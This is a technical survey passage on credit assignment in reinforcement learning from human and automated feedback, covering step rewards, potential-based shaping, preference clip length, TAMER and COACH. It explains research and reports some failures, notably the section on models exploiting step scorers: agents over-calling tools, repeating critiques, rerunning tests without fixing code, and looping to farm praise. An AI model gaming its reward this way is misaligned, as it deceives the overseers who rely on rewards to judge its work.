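The toxicity figure is the score of the worst of four continuations, averaged over the test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger language model, and lower values suggest more fluent text. Sentence rewards cut toxicity by 0.111, compared with 0.062 for the holistic reward, and hardly affected fluency. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with sentence rewards. Each version trained on 200,000 outputs, and the results are averages over three runs.

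The researchers tuned the two versions separately, over the same range of settings. The holistic version ended up with a penalty of 0.3 for drifting from the starting model, three times the other version's 0.1. They found that a stronger penalty makes the text more fluent but also more toxic, so a weaker one would probably have narrowed the toxicity gap. But it would also have made the holistic version less fluent, and it was already behind on both measures.

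The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of placement, because the sentence version also received Perspective's scores for unfinished texts. It provides little evidence about long outputs, since 48 tokens leave room for only a few sentences.

### Why a difference of scores is a safe reward

The cancelling in the toxicity example is a case of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. A potential is any score for an unfinished output, such as an estimate of how promising it looks. The reward for a step is the change in that score:

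step reward = γ × potential after the step − potential before the step

Here γ is the discount, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) treats text generation as undiscounted, so γ is 1.

A trainer can add these step rewards to a reward for the final answer. If every finished output gets a potential of 0, the step rewards for any output add up to minus the starting potential. Suppose the starting potential is 0.3. A sound solution raises it to 0.6 and then 0.9, and it drops to 0 at the end, so the step rewards add up to 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.3. A wrong but impressive solution raises it to 0.95 at once, so its step rewards add up to 0.65 − 0.95 = −0.3. The two solutions' total rewards can differ only in the reward for the final answer, so the step rewards don't change the best policy.

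Other step rewards can change the best policy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each step that a scorer accepts earns 0.1. A correct solution with four accepted steps earns 1.4, while a wrong one with fifteen accepted steps earns 1.5, so the model gains by writing many plausible steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes another process reward, the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This is negative for any probability below 1, so every extra step lowers the total. Ten steps at 0.95 add up to −0.51 and five add up to −0.26, which encourages the model to skip steps.

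Potential-based rewards don't correct a flawed score for the finished text. If Perspective misses an insult, both versions of the toxicity experiment reward it. Potential-based rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but not to help training find it faster, and a misleading potential can slow training down.

### Estimating credit by sampling

The most useful potential would be the expected final reward from each point in the text, because its change over a step is that step's advantage. Trainers can get it without human labels from the Monte Carlo estimates that also serve as step labels. *VinePPO* (2024) uses the estimates directly in training:

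credit for a step = average reward of continuations after it − average reward of continuations before it

The estimates depend on the model that continues the solution, which is useful here because the trainer wants to know how much a step helps that model.

This example returns to the problem about the prime factors of 10101 and assumes the model solves it half the time from the start. In the run below, the model calls 481 prime but recovers and gets the right answer.

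| Point in the run | Success rate of continuations | Credit for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | None |
| After "10101 = 3 × 7 × 481" | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| After "481 is prime" | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Corrected, with the right answer | 1 | +0.625 |

The credits add up to +0.5. If the trainer used only the final reward and subtracted the average of 0.5, every token would get +0.5, and training would make the false claim about 481 more probable. The step-level credits make that claim less probable, although the total is the same.

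Sampling takes a lot of compute, and small samples give noisy estimates. With eight continuations at each point and a success rate near 0.5, the standard error of a step's credit is 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per point. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore estimates credit for longer segments, which need fewer sampling points. It can also give a segment's credit only to its improbable tokens, assuming that these made the difference. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model compare several runs and pick one segment that may have been decisive, then samples only at that segment's two ends.

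### How often is a single reward wrong?

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FORKGRPO*, used sampling to check how often a single reward per run gives the wrong signal. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several passes, but made them write from left to right during training. For each problem, the model wrote eight responses of 256 tokens. The program picked three points in the first response and sampled eight continuations from each.

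The problems were grade-school maths from GSM8K. In the first ten training steps, about 1% to 5% of the segments in successful responses lowered the expected reward, but a single reward for the whole response would have reinforced them. In failed responses, 8% to 38% of segments raised the expected reward. Some responses had almost no advantage overall, for instance because all eight attempts succeeded. Of these responses, 3% to 17% contained at least one segment that changed the expected reward, which a single reward would have ignored.

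These figures suggest that a single reward is mostly right about successes and more often wrong about failures. They probably overstate the problem, though, because each estimate comes from only eight continuations. If the true success rate is 50% at two points, two groups of eight will still have different numbers of successes 80% of the time. Jia and colleagues therefore reduce the credit for small changes. Their formula halves the credit for an apparent gain of 25 percentage points in the success rate and cuts it to a fifth for a gain of 12.5 points.

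To see whether local credit improved learning, they continued training from the same starting model with five random seeds per method.

| Training method | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Sixteen whole responses, one reward each | 88.81% |
| Sampled continuations, compared only with others from the same point | 89.69% |
| Sampled continuations, used only for segment credit | 89.45% |
| Both | 90.31% |

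Segment credit alone did no better than comparing continuations from the same point, although it updated the model on only one response per problem. Combining the two worked best. In the table, the methods with continuations also generated more text per update than the first one. In the main experiment, which used a full training run, the combined method generated 19% to 28% fewer total tokens than the earlier method and reached 90.4% instead of 89.6%. Learning was therefore somewhat faster, but this comparison used only one run per method, and the result may not hold for ordinary left-to-right models.

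### How small should the units be?

Assigning credit to smaller units can locate a fault more precisely, but it leaves less evidence for each unit's credit. Jia and colleagues tested this trade-off by dividing 32 responses among different numbers of sampling points.

| Sampling points after the start | Responses from each point, including the start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 89.14% |
| 1 | 16 | 89.36% |
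| 3 | 8 | 90.31% |
| 7 | 4 | 89.93% |

Accuracy dropped slightly with seven points. This may be because the estimates were noisier and because the extra points fell later in the response, where continuations more often all ended the same way. The position of the points mattered as much as their number. Cutting at fixed positions gave 89.10% accuracy, no better than making no cuts. The best results came from cutting at the ends of sentences or lines, where the model was most uncertain about what to write next.

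Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, found a case where using units smaller than a paragraph did harm. They trained a model to solve maths problems that include pictures. They gave each response one advantage based on its final answer, then weighted each part of the response by how closely the model's internal attention signals linked it to the important regions of the picture.

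| Unit that received its own weight | MathVerse | MathVision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, equal credit everywhere | 45.94% | 28.29% | 37.11% |
| Paragraph | 47.56% | 29.28% | 38.42% |
| Sentence | 47.11% | 26.64% | 36.88% |
| Token | 46.21% | 26.64% | 36.42% |

On average, weighting individual sentences or tokens did worse than giving equal credit. Han and colleagues argue that such small units break up a coherent step, so the weights reflect noise instead of the quality of the reasoning. However, the lower average came entirely from one of the two tests, and the comparison covers only one model and one way of setting the weights.

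Sentences aren't always too small a unit for assigning credit. Sentence-level credit worked for Li and colleagues, but they had a separate score to distribute for each predicted property, while Han and colleagues had only the result of one final answer. Even word-level rewards did well on most automatic metrics in translation, where a model marked individual errors. The best unit size therefore seems to depend on how precisely the feedback source can locate a fault.

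Intermediate answers can also set the boundaries. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Know When to Stop* that reasoning models often reach an answer, then reconsider it and keep reasoning. Their method, DASH, needs no step labels because it cuts the reasoning wherever the model commits to an answer and compares that answer with the known solution. Reasoning that leads to a correct answer gets positive credit, and reasoning that then abandons it gets negative credit.

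DASH raised the average accuracy of plain GRPO from 56.95% to 57.48% on four sets of hard maths problems. It raised the accuracy of Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes a bias related to response length, from 58.13% to 59.45%. But on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%. The test has 30 problems, so this drop amounts to less than one problem, as do some of the gains.

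DASH also gives partial credit to a response that found the right answer and then abandoned it. Removing the partial credit from the GRPO version while keeping the local credit lowered the average to 54.6%, below that of plain GRPO. The improvement thus depended on changing the total reward, which added information, and not on better placement alone.

### Models learn to please the step scorer

Training on a step reward can raise the model's score on that reward while its results get worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Several studies from 2026 report failures of this kind.

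*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with a process reward for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often used up its turns before it produced a final result. The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task, only slightly above the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

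The same thing can happen when the step reward comes from human comments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to criticise answers and rewarded it for matching human critiques. At first, the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, so the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalises critiques that match no human point. With longer training, the model began to repeat the same critiques, and again the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the program that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

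*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar risk for agents that write software. If a model judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can earn the reward by rerunning the same test command without fixing anything. To guard against this, a separate program checks each action for patterns such as repetition and commands that do nothing. It gives −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't earn extra points from this check. An agent could still reduce its penalties by doing less, so the trainers also need a reward for finishing the task.

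Potential-based rewards would remove the incentive to repeat a step. Running the same test a second time leaves the potential unchanged, so the agent gets no reward for it. Any credit the agent gains by fooling the scorer is cancelled when the output ends. The reward for the finished work then has to be reliable, because it alone determines which behaviour is best.

### Training on final answers alone

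The main alternative to step rewards is checking only the final result. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) name DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 as models that became strong at maths and programming, where verifiable rewards can be applied to many responses without a person reading each one.

In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and the model being trained learns to exploit the step scorer. DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers, but found that they helped large-scale training too little to justify the extra computation.

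The 2026 studies support the third objection, since their models still exploited the step scorers, but they don't show that a single reward for the whole output is the best way to use a final answer. *VinePPO*, ForkGRPO and DASH all get their local credit from final answers, without human step labels. So does PRIME, a 2025 method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and the model's own attempts. In experiments by Jia and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, local credit raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in most comparisons, and by 4.1 points for one 14-billion-parameter model.

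When every sampled continuation fails, every step's estimated credit is zero, so sampling can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A person or a proof checker still can, so their step labels provide information that no redistribution of the final reward could supply.

Many long outputs also have no final answer for a program to check. Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks, where several results may be acceptable. Trainers could still sample continuations of a report and score each finished version with a reward model, but that model's mistakes would affect the credit assigned to every paragraph.

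## How long should a clip of behaviour be when people compare clips?

A robot's run or a video game isn't divided into units the way text is divided into sentences, so researchers who ask people to compare clips of behaviour have to decide how long each clip should be. A short clip shows precisely which moment went well or badly, but the viewer may not understand what is happening. A long clip gives more context, but people can watch fewer of them in an hour, and each verdict covers more moments.

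### From a choice between clips to a reward for each moment

The reward model scores a clip by adding up its rewards for each timestep (the unit of time in a simulator). The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two clips' scores into a prediction of which clip a person will choose.

One choice shows only which clip has the larger total value, but several choices together can show the value of single moments. Suppose a simulated robot can step forward, stand still or fall, and a person makes these two choices.

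| Preferred clip | Other clip | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, still, still | Still, still, still | A step forward is worth more than standing still |
| Forward, still, still | Forward, forward, fall | Standing still twice is worth more than a step forward plus a fall |

A step forward is worth more than standing still, so the second choice makes sense only if a fall is worth less than standing still. The reward model can learn this even though nobody labelled the fall itself. The model is usually a neural network, so it also applies what it learns to similar moments.

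Christiano and colleagues point out that a plain sum of rewards over a clip assumes the viewer doesn't care when in the clip something happens. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that someone prefers a clip never exceeds 95%, however much better that clip is.

### Why the 2017 clips lasted one to two seconds

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips in their simulated robotics tasks (15 to 60 timesteps, depending on the task) and 1.7-second clips in Atari games (25 timesteps). Contractors took three to five seconds to compare the average pair.

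The researchers then cut the robotics clips to a single timestep, kept the number of labels at 700, and had a program choose whichever side had the higher true reward. The agents did much worse, and the researchers concluded that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. But 700 pairs of single timesteps contain 1,400 timesteps, while 700 pairs of full clips contain between 21,000 and 84,000. The test shows that agents learn more from a label on a clip than from a label on a single timestep, but it doesn't show which is the better use of a viewer's time. The researchers report that longer clips helped more per clip and less per frame.

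Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun.

Suppose, for illustration, that a viewer needs 3 seconds to make sense of any pair, plus the length of the clip. An hour then yields about 1,160 choices with 0.1-second clips, 800 with 1.5-second clips, and 280 with 10-second clips. Cutting the clip from 1.5 seconds to 0.1 therefore yields only 45% more choices, and each covers a fifteenth as much behaviour.

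Comparing single moments also works badly in games where points are rare. If an agent scores on one timestep in 50, at random, two single moments both contain no points 96% of the time, so the comparison is a tie. Two clips of 25 timesteps both contain no points only 36% of the time. Even so, 1.7 seconds may have been too short for the game Qbert, where an agent trained on human choices never beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert confuse people.

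### Many short clips or a few long ones?

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse the trade-off for a fixed amount of viewing. If people can watch N timesteps and each clip lasts L, a pair uses 2L of them, which leaves N / (2L) pairs. The authors assume that a viewer adds up the reward in the clip, then adds a guess at how well the agent would do afterwards. Their bound on the error in estimating how good the agent's behaviour is has two parts:

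error ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Here γ is the discount, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and ν is the largest possible error in the viewer's guess. The first part is sampling error, which grows with the square root of the clip length because longer clips leave fewer pairs. The second is the viewer's error about the future, which matters less after a longer clip because the future is then more heavily discounted. The table uses 6,000 timesteps and a discount of 0.99.

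| Clip length | Pairs | Sampling error, relative to single moments | Share of the guessing error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 300 | 3.2 | 91% |
| 50 | 60 | 7.1 | 61% |

The best length therefore depends on how badly people guess, which nobody knows in advance. If each timestep earns between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted total is 100. At 95% confidence, clips of 50 timesteps then have a smaller bound than single moments only if the guess can be wrong by about 39 points or more. For a viewer who guesses well, the best length under the formula is very short. But the formula counts only the timesteps watched, not the time people need to understand a scene, which was the main drawback of short clips in 2017. It also treats each clip's value as a number, but people comparing clips only say which is better.

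Assmus and colleagues tested clip lengths from 5 to 40 timesteps on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with six viewing budgets and 4,000 training runs per setting. The best length rose with the budget, as the bound predicts, because a larger budget reduces the sampling error enough to allow longer clips.

The feedback in these experiments came from a program and is far from anything a person could give. The standard budget for each update of the agent was equivalent to 45 pairs of 1,000-step runs, or 90,000 timesteps. With clips of 20 timesteps, that makes 2,250 pairs, and the program voted 50 times on each. Over 100 updates, it made more than 11 million choices, which would take a person about 12,500 hours at four seconds each. As its guess about the future, the program also used the reward the agent actually went on to collect, which a human viewer can't see.

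In the same simulations, the clip method with at least one of its three lengths (5, 20 or 50) outperformed three whole-run methods in all three robot tasks when the runs were longest. The algorithms differed as well as the feedback, so the difference can't be attributed to clip length alone. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained a language model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to make the choices. Comparing sentences worked about as well as P3O, the closest whole-text method, on texts of up to 64 tokens. As the limit rose to 256 tokens, toxicity fell faster with sentence comparisons and more slowly with whole-text comparisons.

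### Do people judge the outcome or the decisions?

Adding up rewards may misdescribe what viewers do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how much reward the agent gave up by acting worse than it could have. In a task without chance events:

regret = best possible total from the clip's start − (reward in the clip + best possible total from its end)

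Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination, 4 steps away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the destination, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. The regret of A is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the regret of B is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose A 98% of the time.

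The summed-reward model needs clips long enough to show the consequences of a move, whereas under the regret model a viewer can penalise a wrong turn as soon as it happens. If the clips ran for six steps and the van in B turned round after two, A would reach the destination and earn −4, while B would still be on the road with −6. The summed-reward model would then favour A too, with a probability of 88%. The regret model requires the viewer to know what the best move was. In the analysis by Assmus and colleagues, the viewer needs only to predict how the agent on screen would continue.

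Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons, choices based on regret always identify a reward function whose optimal behaviour is correct, whatever the clip length. Choices based on summed reward can fail to do this. Adding 2 to the reward at every timestep raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choice doesn't change. But a van that earned −1 for each step before arriving now earns +1, and does best by never arriving. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episode endings that depended on the agent's behaviour.

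Knox and colleagues taught participants the van game, with rewards expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 choices between three-action clips from 50 of them. The prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 56%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made, so regret did better than summed reward, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

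A more flexible model learned how much weight people gave to each part of the formula. The clip's end counted almost as much as the reward inside it (0.94 compared with 1), while the start counted about half as much (0.53). People seem to have considered what could follow the clip more than they corrected for an easy or hard starting position. Similarly, the 2017 contractors favoured progress towards passing a car in the driving game Enduro. The agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the game's real score.

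In tests on 100 randomly generated versions of the van game, a program chose between clips, and each model learned from choices made by its own rule. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often. This shows that judging by regret would be more informative, but it does not show that people judge this way.

Researchers can also influence how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed either rule closely if they saw the relevant quantity calculated for each clip or had been trained in that rule. Rewording the question alone worked only for some rules and settings. Calculating the quantity requires knowing the reward function, which, outside an experiment, is what researchers collect comparisons to learn. Training is more practical, but when people applied it to a new task, their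 choices matched no single rule, perhaps because they were tired. The 2017 instructions already pushed contractors towards summed reward by telling them to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

### Clips that look alike

People make more mistakes when two clips are nearly equally good. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) compared human choices with the true reward on clips of 50 timesteps (1.5 seconds), using 60 pairs for each size of difference. The choices matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. The researchers labelled the clips themselves, so contractors who knew the tasks less well might do worse.

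A longer clip can make a small difference visible. If one robot earns 0.05 more reward per timestep, the gap is 0.5 after 10 timesteps and 2.5 after 50, and the formula's probability of choosing the better robot rises from 62% to 92%. This works only if the advantage is steady. If one robot starts better and the other finishes better, their advantages can cancel out in a longer clip, and the learner would get more information from two short comparisons.

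The usual way of choosing which pairs to show people makes the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. The formula's predictions change fastest when two clips score equally, so small differences between the models matter most there. If the models' estimates of the gap in scores vary by half a point either way, their predictions range from 38% to 62% for two equal clips, but only from 92% to 97% when the true gap is 3. The method therefore tends to select pairs that people find hard to tell apart, and it lowered performance in some of the 2017 tasks.

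Mu and colleagues first let the agent learn a range of behaviours without any reward, then select pairs that combine model disagreement with a large expected difference between behaviours. A simulated rater who guesses on close pairs could tell apart 48% of the selected pairs instead of 33% on one running task, but only 29% instead of 25% on a four-legged robot. In a small test with 20 choices per training run, people also found the selected pairs easier to distinguish. The method also reuses each choice for slightly shorter cuts of the same two clips, assuming the choice still holds.

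### Rewards that depend on earlier events

Suppose an agent should leave a room only after picking up a key, and a clip shows it walking out. The viewer can't judge whether leaving was right without knowing whether the agent has the key, and a reward model whose input is only the current moment has to give the same reward either way. A longer clip helps the viewer if it goes back far enough to show whether the agent picked up the key, but the reward model still needs memory of earlier steps.

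Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model the last four frames in Atari, so they ran their single-moment test only on robots. For tasks where the whole history matters, they suggest a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. Showing the viewer a note such as "has the key" might take less effort than lengthening every clip, but researchers would need to know which facts matter.

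### Who did the comparing, and who set the length?

| Evidence | Who chose between the clips | Clip length |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, main results | Contractors and authors, and separately a program | 1.5 seconds (robots), 1.7 seconds (games) |
| Christiano and colleagues, single-moment test | A program | 1 timestep, against 1.5 seconds |
| Assmus and colleagues, robots | A program | 5 to 50 timesteps |
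| Knox and colleagues, van game | 50 participants | 3 actions |
| Mu and colleagues, labelling errors | The authors | 50 timesteps |
| Mu and colleagues, main training runs | A program | 50 timesteps |

The measured comparisons of clip length in the table all use simulated choices. The main evidence from people is the 2017 observation about rating times, which comes without figures. One to two seconds therefore worked for simple robots and games, but the best length for people may well be different. A better test would give raters the same number of hours at each of several lengths and train an agent on each set of choices.

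Researchers also set the clip length in every row, rather than letting raters choose it. Letting raters choose would suit tasks where some moments need more context than others, but it would complicate the formula, because a constant added to every timestep's reward no longer cancels out when clips differ in length. This could be useful. Knox and colleagues added pairs in which one clip ended earlier so that the summed-reward model could learn how much to penalise each step. A rater's choice of length would also carry information. Someone who stops a clip just after a crash has nearly marked the crash, and a model that only adds up rewards would not use that information.

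## What happens when people reward single actions in real time?

A trainer watching an agent live can judge its actions as they happen by pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad". Each press becomes a number, usually +1 or −1, and the trainer doesn't need a second clip for comparison. The learner then has to work out which action the press refers to and what the trainer meant by it, since the "good" key can mean "that was right", "that was better than usual" or "keep going".

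### TAMER: predicting the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built their TAMER method on the idea that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly knows that it will cause trouble later and can punish the move at once. The agent therefore doesn't need to look ahead. It trains a model, Ĥ, to predict the signal the trainer would give for each action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest prediction:

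chosen action = the a with the largest Ĥ(s, a)

The agent learns from labelled examples to predict the trainer's reward for each action. It learns nothing from moments without feedback, because the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped. It doesn't try random actions. If the action with the highest predicted reward is a bad one, the trainer's punishment lowers that prediction until another action's is higher.

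### Spreading one press over recent actions

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so a press clearly belonged to the latest piece. Many agents act faster than people can react. Knox and Stone assume that each press refers to a single recent action, and give each action a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the one:

credit for an action = probability that the trainer's delay falls between the time since the action ended and the time since it began

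Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second, and the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The last two actions before the trainer presses the button get no credit, because they are too recent for the trainer to have reacted to them. The four actions before those each take up 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second range of possible delays, so each gets a quarter of the credit. Older actions get none.

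TAMER then compares the press with the weighted average of its predictions for the four actions. If it predicted 0.2 for each and the trainer presses +1, the error is 0.8, and the update raises all four predictions. The trainer may have meant to reward only one of the actions, but much of the misplaced credit should average out over many presses.

The right delay depends on the task as well as on the trainer's reflexes. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network that reads the screen, and had people train it to play the Atari game Bowling. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The researchers compared two distributions of delay. One, which Knox and Stone had suggested, has an average of 0.56 seconds and gives less than 1% of the credit to actions 2 to 4 seconds back. The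 other spreads credit evenly from about 0.2 to 4 seconds and gives those actions 53%. Agents learned better with the even spread, though the comparison was small, with nine trainers against eight.

The wide window makes the feedback less precise. The Bowling agent acted about 20 times a second, so each press covered some 76 actions, only a few of which affected the throw. Feedback meant for single actions therefore applied to the last four seconds of play, a longer stretch than the 1.7-second Atari clips that Christiano and colleagues had people compare.

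Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen and found that the trainers sometimes used reward to guide what the agent did next, instead of to judge what it had already done. A learner that applies reward only to past actions credits this encouragement to whatever the agent did just before.

### Praise that depends on what the agent usually does

TAMER works best if the trainer's signal for a given action in a given situation stays the same. Knox and Stone suspected that it changes, because trainers expect more as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with Mechanical Turk workers, who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and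 treats).

The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it walked badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same acceptable detour, and the researchers compared the feedback on its first step.

| The dog's route in rounds one and two | Average feedback on the same step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | +9.8 |
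| Acceptable: a detour around them | −18.3 |
| Good: the shortest safe path | −10.8 |

Workers praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Fatigue could explain that decline, but not why one group praised the same step that another group punished.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent would do on average. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the agent picks the good action 20% of the time, its average is 0.2 and the good action's advantage is 0.8. Once it picks the good action 90% of the time, the advantage is 0.1, and at 100% it is 0. So praise for the action fades as the agent improves, even though the action is as good as ever. A middling action can even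 be praised at first and punished later, as the dog's detour was.

The feedback didn't match the advantage exactly. Taking the detour has zero advantage for a dog that always takes it, so the workers who watched that dog should have given feedback near zero. Instead, they gave the lowest average of any group, possibly because they were punishing the dog for failing to improve. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

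### Why fading praise breaks TAMER and suits COACH

Suppose TAMER has learned from bursts of rapid praise to expect a signal of 5 when a robot stays still, and 3 when it moves forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer, now used to this behavior, gives a single +1. TAMER treats the +1 as a correction and lowers its prediction for staying still. When that prediction drops below 3, the robot moves forward.

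MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were present, it stayed, as intended, until one weak reward for staying made it move forward.

Their own algorithm, COACH, uses the trainer's signal f to change the policy directly:

change in the policy = learning rate × f × the gradient of log π(action)

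This is the REINFORCE update with the trainer's signal in place of the reward minus the baseline. Any positive signal, however weak, makes the action more probable, and giving no signal leaves its probability unchanged. If the trainer stops praising an action the agent has mastered, the agent keeps doing it.

To handle delay, COACH applies each press to the action 0.2 seconds earlier. It also gives some credit to earlier actions through an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions that fades at every step. On the TurtleBot, which acted every 33 milliseconds, the trainer could choose how far back the credit went. A press of +1 or −1 gave an action one second before the target about a fifth of the target's credit. A press of +4 gave an action one minute before the target 83% of the target's credit, so it rewarded the whole sequence.

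The trainer used this for a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then leading it to the cylinder with the ball and pressing +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. But one of the researchers did the training, using strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, and the paper gives no scores. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work with ordinary users.

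*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that COACH with traces converges if the signal is exactly the advantage. An agent's advantages average to zero when weighted by how likely it is to take each action, so feedback on later actions adds noise to an earlier action's credit but doesn't bias it. Real trainers can only estimate the agent's policy from watching it, so their feedback may not match the advantage exactly. The feedback delay also needs adjusting. The neural-network version of COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of just over a second instead of 0.2 seconds.

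### Agents that go in circles to collect praise

Trainers praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, added up the signals from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. Praise outweighed punishment for 45 of them and equaled it for the other. Eight Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment to agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

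Praising good steps more than punishing bad ones is harmless if the agent maximizes only the next signal, but it can ruin the behaviour of an agent that adds up future rewards. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a goal five steps away and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight there earns 5 points and ends the episode. Stepping forward and back earns half a point per loop, indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 25 points and the direct route 4.9. With a discount factor of 0, only the next signal counts, so the robot walks to the goal. The loop would earn nothing if the punishment for a step back exactly cancelled the praise for a step forward, as in undiscounted potential-based shaping, but people don't balance their signals that carefully.

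Knox and Stone tested this on a 30-square maze. Mechanical Turk workers each trained an agent with one of five discounts from 0 to 1, and 42 workers remained after unsuitable data was excluded. Agents reached the goal less often as the discount rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). Across all discounts, 86.6% of trainers created at least one loop that earned more praise than punishment. Some trainers adapted to the agent. At discounts of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot only seemed to respond to punishment.

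These results justify TAMER not looking ahead, but the trainer then has to teach every step of a route and can't simply convey where the goal is. Knox and Stone got around this in the maze by sending the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and continuing to collect signals, so finishing no longer cut off its praise. Agents then did well at every discount below 1, and those with a high discount coped better when the maze changed, because they had learned where the goal was. The loops caused trouble again when the agent updated its estimates mainly for places near its current position, as many algorithms for larger problems do.

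### Fifty trainers and a moving mouse

Most of the early studies used few trainers, but *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. Instead of pressing keys, the participants moved a mouse over a scale to give a value at every decision the agent made. The researchers assumed the same fixed delay between action and feedback for everyone, and argued that a continuous signal makes this reasonable.

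The GUIDE experiments used three tasks: a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the agent had to catch an opponent. GUIDE adds the trainer's value to the task reward and trains the agent to accumulate the total. Treating feedback this way can lead the agent to repeat a loop of actions for more reward, but the scoring in the two maze games offers some protection. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for success, so if the trainer's values stay between −1 and 1 and are added unscaled, no step in a loop can earn more than zero.

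Trainers gave ten minutes of feedback, although a later paper that reuses the data says five for Bowling. During that time, a neural network learned to imitate each trainer, and it then gave feedback in the trainer's place for another ten minutes of training. The researchers report that, in the best case, the success rate was 30% higher than that of the same kind of algorithm without human feedback.

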